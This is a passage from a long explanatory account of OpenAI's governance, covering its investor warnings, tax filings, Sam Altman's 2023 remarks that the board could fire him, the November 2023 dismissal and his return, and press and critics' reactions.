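Toner later described this dependence as severe. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reported her account that the board learned of ChatGPT's release on Twitter. She and McCauley also accused Altman of working against the board's oversight. OpenAI's new board denied this (The Decoder, *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*). Both sides had a stake in the dispute, and none of this was public before the dismissal. In March 2024, after a law firm reviewed the events, OpenAI said its enlarged board would make better governance procedures a priority.

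## What investors were told about their money and their say

OpenAI's investors had no vote on who joined the board. From 2019, OpenAI also published several warnings that they might not get their money back, some much blunter than standard investment disclaimers. It did not mention in any of these warnings that the board could dismiss the chief executive.

### The purple notice of 2019

Investors in OpenAI's partnership, and employees too, signed paperwork that began with a large purple box. OpenAI showed the box to the public in its announcement of March 2019, and Aprill and colleagues transcribe the text. OpenAI made four points in it:

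- The partnership existed to advance the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that safe AGI is developed and benefits all of humanity.
- The general partner's duty to that mission, and to the principles in OpenAI's published Charter, came before any obligation to make a profit.
- The partnership might never make a profit, and the general partner did not have to make one.
- The general partner could put any or all of the cash flow back into research and related expenses, without any obligation to the limited partners.

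The last point was probably the harshest for an investor, because it meant that even a profitable OpenAI could pay out nothing. The profit cap set a maximum return but no minimum, so someone who had invested $10 million with a cap of 100 times that amount could receive anything from zero to $1 billion. The general partner, which the nonprofit controlled, decided how much cash to distribute.

Brockman and Sutskever wrote in the post that everyone who signed agreed to put the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". To avoid a competitive race that would displace safety work, OpenAI was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors then got nothing. It had no commercial products planned, and hoped to work out how to earn a return only after it had created safe AGI. The two founders also reserved the right to change the arrangement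 as the world changed.

OpenAI also mentioned a provision in the paperwork under which the nonprofit "retains control". This was the closest its 2019 publications for investors came to addressing who could remove Altman.

### The tax returns

OpenAI described some of the same terms to the tax authority. It wrote about control and charitable purposes in almost the same words in its returns for 2020 and 2021. An officer signed the 2020 return under penalties of perjury on 15 November 2021. In both returns, OpenAI added that the partnership could not do anything that would endanger the nonprofit's tax exemption.

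The returns include a requirement, missing from the 2019 post, that contracts between the partnership and the nonprofit be either at arm's length, meaning on terms that strangers would agree to, or on terms better for the nonprofit. Investors had therefore accepted that the nonprofit might get a better deal from their company than an outsider would.

An investor who had read the purple notice would have learned little new from the tax returns. The returns were more useful to outsiders, who could see that OpenAI had made the same claims about control in a sworn filing as in a blog post. Neither return's account of the partnership compares an investment to a donation.

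### The donation warning of 2023

That comparison appeared on a page of OpenAI's website called "Our structure", which quoted the operating agreement of OpenAI Global, LLC, the capped-profit company in which Microsoft had its stake. OpenAI warned that an investment was high-risk and that investors could lose their capital and see no return. It advised them to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know "what role money will play in a post-AGI world". Much the same text as in the purple notice appeared below this. *Investments are donations*, an article on the German technology news site heise online, describes the warning as set in black and pink.

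The line about never making a profit was already in the purple notice, though people sometimes quote it as part of the 2023 warning. "Our structure" publicly added the explicit statement that investors could lose their capital, along with the advice to think of themselves as donors. OpenAI's reason for that advice was that it might succeed so completely that money stopped mattering. This was odd, as heise online noticed, because start-ups normally tell investors that they may fail.

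The warning was very probably public before the dismissal on 17 November 2023, though the evidence does not settle the month. OpenAI rewrote "Our structure", the page that carried it, after the restructuring of October 2025, and the warning is no longer there. Aprill and colleagues read the earlier version on 20 December 2023, a month after the dismissal, so their quotations do not prove that it was online before. That version names OpenAI Global, which OpenAI formed on 28 December 2022, so it cannot be older than that. People arguing online about the dismissal were also quoting the text while they still wondered whether Microsoft could influence the outcome, and OpenAI is unlikely to have published a new warning to investors in the middle of that crisis. Similar wording could have been in private paperwork for longer.

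OpenAI wrote on the page that "every investor and employee" was subject to the operating agreement, so it evidently meant the terms to reach all of them. Read literally, however, the warning about investing in OpenAI Global was addressed to Microsoft more than to anyone else, because Microsoft owned part of that company directly, while the venture capital firms and employees had their stakes through the holding company.

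Not For Private Gain pointed out in 2025 that OpenAI used the operating agreement to create a contractual duty to put the mission first, as well as to warn people. An investor who later complained that the company had sacrificed profit for the mission would have had to explain away an agreement that expressly allowed it. The donation line was still being quoted in September 2025, shortly before the restructuring gave all the owners ordinary shares.

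### Money, mission and control

OpenAI asked its investors to accept a weak claim on profits, a weak say in how the company was run, and the condition that its mission came before their interests. Ordinary shareholders can lose their money but do have a vote, while holders of non-voting shares still have a normal claim on the profits.

| What OpenAI published | Date | Loss of money | Priority of the mission | Control |
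|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purple notice and the post around it | March 2019 | There might never be a profit or a payout | Mission and Charter before profit | The nonprofit's board controls the company |
| Tax returns for 2020 and 2021 | November 2021 and November 2022 | Not covered in the account of the partnership | Charitable purposes before maximising profit | The nonprofit controls the partnership through the general partner |
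| "Our structure", with the donation warning | 2023 | Investors could lose all their capital | Mission and Charter before profit | The nonprofit controls the development of AGI |

Investors had to infer that the board could dismiss Altman without consulting them or getting their consent. The nonprofit's board controlled the company, and control of a company normally includes choosing who runs it. Limited partners take no part in management. A venture capital firm's lawyers could have made the inference in minutes.

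Nothing OpenAI published stopped the directors from consulting Microsoft or a large venture capital firm before they acted. At most companies, a board about to dismiss a founder would consult its main backers, so investors could reasonably have expected a call as a courtesy. OpenAI's public descriptions of its agreements with investors included no right to advance notice, though the full agreements were private and might have given somebody that right.

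Companies that sell shares to the public usually list dependence on a few key people among their risks. OpenAI's published warnings did not mention dependence on Altman. OpenAI warned investors that the business might fail and that money might not matter in a future economy, but not that the board and the chief executive might fall out.

### Altman's "very strange decision"

On a visit to Abu Dhabi in June 2023, Altman explained why OpenAI would not be selling shares to the public any time soon. Shin (2023), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public now*, reports him saying that once OpenAI developed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, it would probably make decisions that "public market investors would view very strangely". He called the chance of having to make "a very strange decision" one day "nontrivial", and he did not want Wall Street to sue him over it. He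 also said that he held no equity because he wanted to be "non-conflicted".

This fairly summarized the priority that OpenAI's paperwork gave to the mission. It was also a public reminder, five months before the dismissal, that OpenAI might deliberately act against its investors' financial interests.

But Altman spoke of decisions that "we" would make, and he gave no example. Listeners would probably have imagined OpenAI holding back a product or giving up revenue, with Altman in charge of the decision. Shin understood him that way and wrote that Altman wanted to keep control of OpenAI and have full autonomy from shareholders. On that reading, the structure protected Altman from investors. It also allowed the board to act against him, but nothing in the reported remarks would have made an investor think of that.

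### What investors paid in 2023

Despite the warnings, a group of venture capital firms bought just over $300 million of shares in April 2023 at a valuation of $27 billion to $29 billion, according to Techzine's *OpenAI now valued at over $27 billion*. The buyers included Tiger Global, Sequoia Capital, Andreessen Horowitz, Thrive, K2 Global and Founders Fund. Techzine calls the deal both new funding and a tender offer, in which employees or early investors sell existing shares and the company gets none of the money. Reuters' *OpenAI closes $300 million funding round at $27 billion-$29 billion valuation* (2023) uses "funding round" in the headline but "share sale" in the text.

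By September the price had roughly tripled. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly exploring share sale on an up to $90B valuation* (2023) relays a Wall Street Journal report of 26 September that OpenAI was discussing a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of $80 billion to $90 billion. OpenAI was telling investors it expected $1 billion of revenue that year and many billions more in 2024. On 19 October Fortune (2023) put the valuation under discussion at $86 billion, which is 86 times that year's expected revenue.

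Since 2019, OpenAI had kept its old warnings to investors but added a conventional sales pitch. In 2019 it had no commercial products planned, and it described its first investors, who included Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, as "mission-aligned" and "impact-focused". A charitable foundation could naturally view an investment in the spirit of a donation. Tiger Global seems much less likely to have thought this way about shares that OpenAI was promoting with revenue forecasts.

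The firms that bought in April got little say in return, and none of the seven directors at the time came from them. At a valuation of about $28 billion, their $300 million came to roughly 1 percent of the company, split among six or more firms, and stakes that small rarely bring a board seat at any company. Small shareholders in an ordinary company can still hope that larger ones will restrain the board, but no shareholder of any size could do so at OpenAI.

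### Why the warnings seemed to matter so little

Investors may have treated the warnings as boilerplate, although only part of the text was standard. Every risky investment comes with a notice that the money may be lost, and Aprill and colleagues call that part of OpenAI's warning conventional. They describe the rest as unusual, especially the statement that the company had no obligation to make a profit. OpenAI also put the notice in a purple box at the top of the paperwork, which suggests that it wanted investors to read it.

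Altman sent Elon Musk a four-page term sheet for the for-profit arm in 2018, but Musk admitted at the 2026 trial that he had not read all of it (The Verge, *Did Musk even read the OpenAI term sheet?*, 2026). Musk's adviser Jared Birchall did look at a term sheet for the for-profit. In an email to Shivon Zilis, which Lopatto (2026) quoted in her trial coverage, he called it a "pretty plain vanilla for-profit structure" and thought its investors would be very focused on their returns.

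These examples show that the terms could look ordinary to someone used to investment documents, but they are weak evidence about the investors of 2023. Musk was a donor and did not invest in the partnership, and a term sheet is only a summary, so it may not have included the purple notice. Musk also had a reason to play down how much he had read, because the case depended partly on whether he had sued too late.

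Another possibility is that investors understood the risk and paid less because of it. The valuations cannot rule this out. Suppose a buyer in October 2023 saw a 2 percent chance that the board would do something that destroyed half the company's value. The expected loss would be

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01,

or 1 percent of the price. On $86 billion that is less than $1 billion, and the range in the September reports was $10 billion wide. A sensible discount for a small risk would have been invisible from outside, so a high valuation does not show that investors ignored the board.

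The tender offer survived the crisis, but that does not settle whether buyers had overlooked the risk in October either. GZERO Media, which names Thrive, Sequoia and Khosla Ventures as the lead investors before the dismissal, wondered whether the turmoil would dampen enthusiasm. Apparently it did not, since Fortune (2023) reported on 23 December that OpenAI was about to complete the sale at the same $86 billion valuation, with more demand than there were shares. If buyers had overlooked the risk, they might have been expected to demand a lower price after the dismissal. But by December Altman was back and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone, so investors may have thought that a second attempt was unlikely.

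Clearer evidence that investors valued OpenAI less because of the nonprofit's control comes from 2024. According to Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, OpenAI would have to repay a $6.6 billion investment with 9 percent interest if it did not change its structure within two years. Michael Labriola, a lawyer who had advised another AI company on its fundraising, told Transformer that removing the charity's control would make OpenAI considerably more valuable to investors. There is no public sign of a similar condition in the 2023 sales. Investors may have begun to worry only after the dismissal, but the 2023 buyers may also have lacked bargaining power, because people who buy shares from employees have much less power to demand a new corporate structure than people who invest $6.6 billion in the company.

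The most likely explanation is that most investors knew the board had the power but thought it would hardly ever use it. After the dismissal, an investor told WIRED that directors were not supposed to be "activists". In finance, an activist is usually a shareholder who buys a stake to force a change of strategy or management. The word doesn't fit directors who dismiss a chief executive well, since doing so is one of a board's ordinary jobs. The investor seems to have assumed that this board would leave Altman to run the business.

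The remark came from someone whose investment the directors had just put at risk, and who had a strong incentive to present the dismissal as a breach of an understanding. But an investor could have formed that expectation earlier. Hoffman, whose foundation had invested, was a director until early 2023. When new directors joined in 2021, OpenAI's announcement quoted Altman and Brockman, which made the board look like part of Altman's team. None of this was a promise, and the investors' own paperwork put the mission ahead of their returns. An investor who expected the board to leave Altman alone was relying on how boards of successful start-ups usually behave.

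## What Altman said in 2023 about being removable

Between February and June 2023, Sam Altman described OpenAI's governance in an essay, on two podcasts, in testimony to the US Senate and at conferences in Abu Dhabi and San Francisco. He was mostly explaining why investors' money would not corrupt the company. On 22 June he told the San Francisco audience that the board could fire him, and people went back to that remark when it did.

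### From the February essay to the Senate hearing

In *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, a statement of principles OpenAI published on 24 February 2023, Altman wrote that he wanted the benefits of AGI, access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". He also described OpenAI's promise to assist other organisations instead of racing them in the late stages of AGI development, its cap on returns, and the nonprofit's power to override for-profit interests. He worried that a company seeking unlimited profit might release something catastrophic. He did not discuss what would happen if the chief executive was the problem.

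The journalist Kara Swisher interviewed Altman on 21 March 2023 for her podcast, On with Kara Swisher. The interview was released two days later, and Fortune (2023) then quoted it. Swisher asked him about Elon Musk's complaint that OpenAI had become a profit-maximising company controlled by Microsoft. Altman denied it and said that if OpenAI became enormously valuable, almost all the money would go to "the nonprofit that controls us".

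Near the end, Swisher asked Altman whether he thought about his impact on humanity and the power that came with it. He said he thought more about what OpenAI would do. When she asked if it was out of his hands, he said no, "the responsibility is with me at some level", but it was a team effort. He didn't mention that a board supervised him, though this would have been a natural moment to do so. In the interview, he proposed supervision by governments, with government auditors in OpenAI's buildings who had access to unreleased models and internal plans, and a global regulator for companies building AGI.

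Lex Fridman, another podcaster, released a longer interview on 25 March. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Fridman asked how OpenAI had moved away from being purely a nonprofit. Altman replied, "Our nonprofit is still fully in charge." He said the nonprofit had voting control and could cancel equity or let OpenAI merge with another organisation.

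Fridman then suggested AGI might make Altman and a handful of others the most powerful people on Earth, and asked, "Do you worry that power might corrupt you?" Altman said, "For sure." He wanted decisions about the technology and "who is running this technology" to become more democratic over time, though OpenAI had not worked out how. He thought it would be "really bad" for one person to be in control. He said he did not have or want "super voting power" or control of the board.

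On 16 May Altman appeared before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. His written testimony deserves more weight than a podcast answer because OpenAI could choose every word in advance. Most of it was about subjects other than the board's power to remove him. Altman described how customers used OpenAI's products and how the company handled privacy, children's safety, disinformation and cybersecurity. He said OpenAI had tested its GPT-4 model for more than six months before releasing it. He asked the senators to consider licensing or registering AI models above a certain level of capability, with safety standards that could change as the technology did, and to look at international oversight.

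Near the beginning he listed five provisions that were meant to keep OpenAI focused on its mission:

1. The principal entity was the nonprofit, a public charity.
2. The for-profit operations had profit caps and sat under a subsidiary that the nonprofit "fully controlled".
3. Directors had to carry out their fiduciary duties in furtherance of the mission, and the nonprofit's main beneficiary was "humanity, not OpenAI investors".
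4. A majority of the board was independent, a claim that went out of date that July.
5. Binding legal commitments capped the profits of investors and employees, and the nonprofit kept whatever was left.

He added that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

The third provision came closest to addressing dismissal, but Altman did not tell the senators that a duty to the mission could require the directors to remove him. He also did not describe how the directors supervised him or mention that he was a director himself.

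In Abu Dhabi in early June, as Shin reported, he defended OpenAI's freedom to make decisions that investors would find strange.

### The answer of 22 June

At the Bloomberg Technology Summit in San Francisco on 22 June, Bloomberg journalist Emily Chang told Altman that he had an incredible amount of power and asked, "Why should we trust you?"

Altman answered, "You shouldn't." According to Fast Company's *Sam Altman*, which has the fullest text of the answer, he continued, "No one person should be trusted here. I don't have super voting shares." He then said the line that people remember: "The board can fire me. I think that's important." He also said that the technology's benefits, access to it and its governance belonged to "humanity as a whole", and that people should not trust one company "and certainly not one person".

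Analytics India Magazine also quotes Altman as saying that the board "over time, needs to be democratised to include all of humanity". Fast Company does not include this sentence, so it must have shortened his answer.

In March 2023, Altman told Fridman that he distrusted one-person control, had no special votes and wanted democratic governance. In June he repeated these claims and added that the board could fire him.

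When Chang asked Altman for reasons to trust him, he gave the disarming reply that no one person should be trusted. This was a view about how to govern a powerful technology, so nobody could check it as they could check a fact. Somebody still had to run OpenAI, so the rest of his answer needed to explain what would restrain that person.

Super-voting shares carry several votes each. A founder who holds them, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, can own a minority of a company and still choose its directors. Altman pointed out that he had none, but this was a smaller concession than it sounded, because no shares of any kind carried a vote on who joined the nonprofit's board. He did not mention in his answer that he had a seat on that board, which at the time gave him one vote in seven on who the other directors were.

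Altman was legally correct that the board could fire him. On that day, the four outside directors together could have done it without an executive's vote. But by "can" he may have meant that the board had the authority to dismiss him, or that it could realistically go through with it. His listeners could not tell which he meant, and he may not have had the difference in mind.

The directors chose one another, so the claim that governance belonged to humanity was an aspiration. Altman evidently saw this, because he said the board needed to become more democratic, but neither published version of his answer includes a method or a date. A board that answered to the public would have been a much better reason not to worry about him than the board OpenAI had. In practice, the directors were struggling even to add members. Altman said in 2024 that once the board had shrunk to six, "we couldn't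 agree on who to add".

### The argument behind the remark

As an answer to "Why should we trust you?", the remark about the board depends on an argument that Altman did not spell out:

1. The board has the legal power to dismiss him.
2. The directors will find out about anything serious enough to justify it.
3. They will be willing to do it.
4. The dismissal will last.
5. Therefore the public does not need to rely on Altman's good character.

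| Premise | Did Altman assert it in 2023? | The nearest he came |
|---|---|---|
| Legal power | Yes | "The board can fire me" |
| Information | No | He told Swisher that government auditors should see OpenAI's unreleased work |
| Willingness | Only indirectly | He told the Senate that directors had a duty to the mission |
| A lasting result | No | He told Fridman that the nonprofit was "fully in charge" |

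The conclusion needs all four premises. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the board certainly has the legal power, and that there is a 70 percent chance that it learns of serious misconduct, a 70 percent chance that it then acts, and a 70 percent chance that its decision lasts. The chance that the safeguard works is

1 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34,

or about one in three. Each step looks fairly reliable, but the safeguard fails more often than it works. Altman vouched only for the step that was hardly in doubt.

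The premise about what the board knew was a particular problem because the outside directors got some of their information about OpenAI from Altman. His proposal for auditors suggests he thought outsiders needed direct access to judge what OpenAI was doing. He proposed auditors for governments, and nothing he said in these interviews indicates that the directors had anything similar.

A director can have a clear duty to act and still hesitate to remove a successful founder, especially on incomplete evidence. Even if all four premises were true, the public would still have to trust the directors to use their power well. That would mean trusting a few people the public did not choose, instead of one person.

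Altman was answering live, so his words should not be read as strictly as a legal brief. He said that the board's power was important, not that it was enough, and in the same answer he advised people not to trust any one company, which would include its board. At the same event he called for certification, external audits and safety tests for the most powerful models. Fortune (2023) reported that on 16 November, the day before his dismissal, he was still saying that sufficiently powerful AI might need "collective global supervision". He probably regarded the board as one safeguard among several. But the outside safeguards he wanted were mostly still proposals that summer, so the board was the main existing check on him.

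### How the press received it

Two reporters who covered the summit paid little attention to the remark. Robison (2023), in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*, published that afternoon, focused on money. Altman had joked that he might take a single share so he would never have to explain his lack of equity again. Robison noted that Altman sat on the nonprofit's board and had originally gone without a stake to help keep most of its members independent, but did not quote the line about being fired. Robison did quote Altman's mentor, the investor Paul Graham, who had suggested in March that one reason Altman worked on something that would not make him richer was that "he likes power".

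Fast Company put the exchange last in a list of seven quotations but used it for the headline, "You should not trust Sam Altman". Its scepticism was about democratic control of AI, on which it commented, "Good luck with that." Neither report discussed whether the board would really dismiss him or could make a dismissal last. Two articles are a small sample, but the lack of interest is understandable, since almost every chief executive has a board with the legal power to fire them.

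After 17 November, Altman's earlier statement that the board could fire him looked like a prediction. While he was out of his job, Analytics India Magazine wrote that he had known "well in advance" that the board might fire him, although he had said only that it had the power to do so. The article also said he was unlikely to return.

After Altman returned, the remark looked like a broken promise. Guest and Meaker (2023) wrote in the WIRED article *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* that Altman had presented OpenAI's structure on his world tour as a "firebreak" against irresponsible development. They quoted the philosopher Toby Ord: "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad." By "fire", Ord meant remove for good, since the directors did dismiss Altman but failed to keep him out.

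"Firebreak" fairly summarizes Altman's June answer but overstates what he said in the months before it, when he mostly described the structure as a restraint on profit. Still, other people also heard a promise of accountability. *What's going on with OpenAI's messaging*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum written after the crisis, lists among OpenAI's public messages that a capable "board of advisors" oversaw Altman, and says that he had made this point explicitly in an interview. The phrase is legally inaccurate, because advisers cannot dismiss anyone.

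### Altman's account of the dismissal

Altman gave his longest public account of his November 2023 dismissal in a second interview with Fridman in March 2024, printed in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. He said he could not get much of an explanation when the board dismissed him on the Friday afternoon. He was confused and angry, but he thought "the board gets to do this" and started thinking about a smaller research project. That evening OpenAI's executives told him they intended to fight the decision.

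By Altman's account, two directors phoned on Saturday morning to ask whether he would discuss coming back. He did not want to at first, but then he thought about the staff, partners and shareholders and set conditions. These included new directors, because he did not believe he could work with the same board again. Through the weekend he kept hearing that an agreement was close, but on Sunday evening the directors appointed another interim chief executive instead. He called this the low point of the affair. More than a year later he told Bloomberg that it had been "real deception", according to Quartz.

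If this is accurate, Altman at first accepted the authority he had described in June, and the directors reopened the question the next morning. He had an obvious interest in presenting himself as a reluctant participant, and two of the former directors have accused him of working against their oversight. His account does include some unflattering details. He told Fridman that after accepting the decision he "clearly did fight it", though he thought he could justify doing so. He also described the directors fairly generously, as "well-meaning people on the whole" who had made a poor decision under pressure.

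### From "the board did that" to "it didn't quite work"

Altman said little about governance immediately after his return. In an interview published on 30 November (Axios, *Altman*, 2023), he called better governance a priority but asked for patience.

In January 2024, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Altman discussed his earlier remark with Brad Stone of Bloomberg. "The board did that," he said, according to *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was 'wild'* (Pringle, 2024). He said he had been "super caught off-guard", but that "this is the structure" and the board "did have all of the power there". Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, attributed his return to pressure from employees who thought it was right.

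Altman's one complaint about the structure concerned accountability. In Pringle's text, he says that it is important to have "an entity that confides", probably a mishearing of "an entity that can fire us", and adds that this entity "has got to have some accountability too".

He expanded on the complaint in the March interview, when Fridman asked whether the board had had too much power. Altman said that boards should have a lot of power, but that most answer to shareholders, while the directors of a nonprofit "don't really answer to anyone but themselves". He wanted OpenAI's board to answer to the world as a whole, as far as was practical. This was close to his June wish for a more democratic board, though the board had since removed him, which gave him a personal reason to want it to be accountable.

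Later Fridman asked Altman whether he trusted himself with the power that would come from building AGI first, which was nearly the same question Chang had asked. Altman began with his usual answer, that no one person should have total control of OpenAI or AGI, but then qualified it. He said the board had "the legal ability to fire me", but "in practice, it didn't quite work", which he called "its own kind of governance failure". He said he could defend what he had done, but that it was now harder to look Fridman in the eye and say, "the board can just fire me."

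With this, Altman gave up an assumption he had never stated in 2023, that a dismissal would last. He still held to the rest of his June answer, that he did not want super-voting control and that no company should make such decisions without government rules.

He thought the old board had answered to nobody and had also failed to carry out its decision. Both criticisms can be true, because the directors had no superior who could overrule them but depended on the cooperation of people who could leave. The two problems need different remedies, because making directors answer to someone else would not by itself help them carry out an unpopular dismissal, and might make them less willing to try.

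### The clip in court

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, was disputing OpenAI's claim that the nonprofit's board controlled the business when he played the jury a short clip of the March 2024 interview. Luciano-Adams (2026), in *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*, took Altman to be acknowledging the former directors' complaint that he had *de facto* control over the board. But Altman had said only that the dismissal did not work in practice, which could be because staff and investors resisted it, whether or not he controlled the directors.

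Molo pressed Altman on the conditions for his return, which included the old board's departure and a new one vetted with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Under later questioning by OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, Altman clarified that the outgoing board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed a new board. Both descriptions fit the public record, since the directors made the formal decisions but Altman helped set the terms for his return and the new board.

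Altman told the jury that he returned at the board's invitation because he cared about the mission and the people, and that he could have had a "much easier life" at Microsoft. He called the dismissal "an incredible betrayal" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." Musk's lawyers used testimony from Mira Murati, Ilya Sutskever and Helen Toner to challenge his honesty, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*. The verdict was based on when Musk had sued, so it did not settle whose account of the dismissal was right.

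## What outsiders made of the board's power before the crisis

By June 2023, when Sam Altman said that the board could fire him, people outside OpenAI had been commenting on its structure for four years. They wrote mostly about money, secrecy and Microsoft, and rarely mentioned that the board might remove the chief executive. Some thought the nonprofit's control would protect the public. Others thought financial interests would prevail regardless of the legal documents, and several found the arrangement odd but did not look into it.

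### Reactions to the change of 2019

Nonprofit Quarterly (2019), a magazine about the charity sector, was scornful of OpenAI's announcement that March. Ruth McCambridge wrote that OpenAI had "switched sectors willy-nilly" and added sarcastically that its intentions were pure. She suggested calling the rule that only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the new partnership "partial inurement". Inurement means that a charity's insiders profit from its funds, which American law forbids, and she was implying that OpenAI would let its directors do this to a limited extent.

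McCambridge also wrote, wrongly, that OpenAI would cease to be a nonprofit. The charity survived and controlled the new company. She reported that the nonprofit's board would govern the partnership, and she named all eight directors, but she did not discuss what they could do with their authority.

McCambridge was working from OpenAI's announcement, but her list includes Sue Yoon and not Shivon Zilis, whom the announcement now names. OpenAI probably named Yoon at first and edited the announcement after Zilis joined.

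Alex Irpan, an AI researcher, wrote a more careful response on 12 March 2019, the day after the announcement. He did not share it widely at the time because "lots of people were yelling", and it came out in June 2020 as *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*. Irpan described critics who felt betrayed that a nonprofit had taken up with investors, and he set out their questions:

- After one restructuring, what would prevent further moves towards profit?
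- Could the cap on returns rise from 100 times the investment to 1,000 times?
- Could the directors with stakes "leverage their wealth to take over the board's decision making"?

The 2019 limits on the number and votes of directors with financial stakes partly answered the last question, but a wealthy director could still persuade colleagues, and the directors chose their own successors. OpenAI had promised very little on the other two questions, because its founders had reserved the right to change the arrangement. The caps ended in October 2025.

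The question about wealthy directors was a good one because it concerned who would hold power inside the board. However, its premise was that money was the danger. The outside directors did lose their majority in 2023, but because three of them had left and nobody had replaced them.

On the other side, Irpan described people who saw AGI as a serious near-term possibility, with a chance of at least 5 percent. They thought OpenAI needed billions of dollars to have any influence over how AGI arrived, so a for-profit arm was a necessary evil. Irpan put the chance of AGI at only 10 percent by 2045, but he mildly favoured the change. He thought it would be good for a company with a safety team to have the money to build AGI if it came soon, and that otherwise some venture capitalists who "knew the risks" would lose money.

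Irpan's scenarios did not include a dispute between the board and the chief executive, but he did notice how much OpenAI depended on its staff. He expected its researchers to leave quickly for other labs if it turned into another Theranos, the fraudulent blood-testing company. He saw departures as a check on a bad company, but staff can also threaten to leave to put pressure on a board, as OpenAI's did in November 2023.

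Irpan also wrote that the for-profit side now employed the safety and policy teams along with the engineers, while the nonprofit kept educational programmes and some "policy initiatives", a phrase he did not understand. He did not connect this with the board, but it suggests that the directors had few people of their own to tell them what was going on in the business.

His best observation was that OpenAI's defenders kept explaining its reasoning to critics who already understood the reasoning but did not think OpenAI believed it. This may also explain why the rules about the board got so little scrutiny. The voting rules looked sensible enough to people who took OpenAI at its word, and those who thought it was insincere assumed the rules were just for show.

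A better defence of the structure would have relied more on the board than on the profit cap, because investors could not replace directors who turned down a profitable but dangerous project. This protection worked only if the directors were willing to use their authority, including against the people running the company, so supporters of the structure should have asked how a dismissal would work.

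On LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss AI risk at length, a link post titled *OpenAI LP* reproduced the main points of the announcement and drew no comments. This is only weak evidence of indifference, since members could have discussed the change in other threads.

### Karen Hao's report of 2020

In February 2020 the journalist Karen Hao published an investigation of OpenAI in MIT Technology Review, after three days at its office. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summarised it on 18 February. Hao found a "misalignment" between what OpenAI said publicly and how it operated privately. She thought it had become obsessed with secrecy, its image and its employees' loyalty, though she did not dismiss its humanitarian mission.

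Some of her evidence was about the Charter, OpenAI's 2018 statement of principles, which investors had agreed to put ahead of profit. OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to it, and Greg Brockman recited it "like scripture". The Next Web commented that people can twist such a text to suit a new need, which for OpenAI was revenue. The same worry applies to the board, because its directors owed their duty to a mission that they largely interpreted themselves.

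Readers of Hao's report mostly focused on money and openness. *OpenAI Under Fire*, an item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said that OpenAI had swapped its ideals for cash and that critics saw the hundredfold cap as a ploy that encouraged people to expect exaggerated returns. Inverse's *OpenAI’s idealism was no match for capitalism* highlighted profit, transparency and diversity.

Elon Musk, who had left the board two years earlier, responded by calling for transparency and regulation. According to Inverse, he also tweeted that his confidence in Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, "for safety is not high". He did not suggest that the board should act.

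A reader commenting on Slashdot's *The Messy, Secretive Reality Behind OpenAI's Bid To Save the World* (18 February 2020) came closer to the question of what directors would do. The reader rejected the idea that a "primary fiduciary duty" could be about anything except "greed and short-term gain", and thought modern corporations had already disproved it.

This was wrong as a statement of charity law but deserved more attention as a prediction of how directors would behave. Its evidence, however, came from companies whose shareholders can replace the board, and OpenAI had no shareholders who could do that. Greed also does not easily explain why the directors put at risk, in November 2023, a business that investors valued at more than $80 billion.

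### Musk's charge that Microsoft was in control

On 17 February 2023, a few weeks after Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion, Musk tweeted that OpenAI had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft".

*Elon Musk lashes out at the ChatGPT sensation he helped create* (Hetzner, 2023) covered the tweet for Fortune the same day. The article cited OpenAI's website, which said that a nonprofit governed the partnership and had ultimate control over its intellectual property. But the photo caption stated as fact that Microsoft was "now effectively controlling the company", and the article did not help readers choose between the two positions. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the magazine.

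Hetzner thought Musk could do little except complain in public, since he had no stake in OpenAI and no seat on its board. The article mentioned his relationship with Zilis, who was still a director, but did not suggest he had any influence through her.

Altman responded to Musk's claims on Kara Swisher's podcast in March, saying that most of them were untrue and that OpenAI was an independent company. "Microsoft doesn't even have a board seat on us," he said (Prakash, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls Elon Musk a ‘jerk’*).

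Altman was right that Microsoft had no board seat. It stood to receive a large share of the capped-profit company's profits, but it had no vote on who ran OpenAI. His reply, however, answered a narrower claim than Musk's. Musk had written "effectively controlled", which suggests influence other than a vote, and a company that supplies most of the money can make a decision very expensive without voting on it.

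Musk had not given evidence for the broader claim either. His tweet named no decision that Microsoft had forced on OpenAI, and he was more cautious in interviews that spring. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that Microsoft "has a very strong say", according to gHacks' *Nadella answers Musk on whether Microsoft controls OpenAI*. OnMSFT's *Elon Musk claims Microsoft controls ChatGPT creator OpenAI, Satya Nadella disagrees* reports a more specific worry, that Microsoft's investment had given it rights to OpenAI's software and model weights, the numbers a trained model needs to run. This was a better argument than the tweet because it could in principle be checked against contracts.

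Semafor's *The secret history of Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and OpenAI* (24 March 2023) reported, citing eight people familiar with the events, that Musk had proposed in early 2018 to take control of OpenAI and run it himself. Altman, Brockman and others refused. Musk left and stopped payments on a planned donation of about $1 billion. The article also gave the opinion that the dispute had little to do with OpenAI's for-profit status and more to do with Musk's ego, his wish for power and his real concern about AI.

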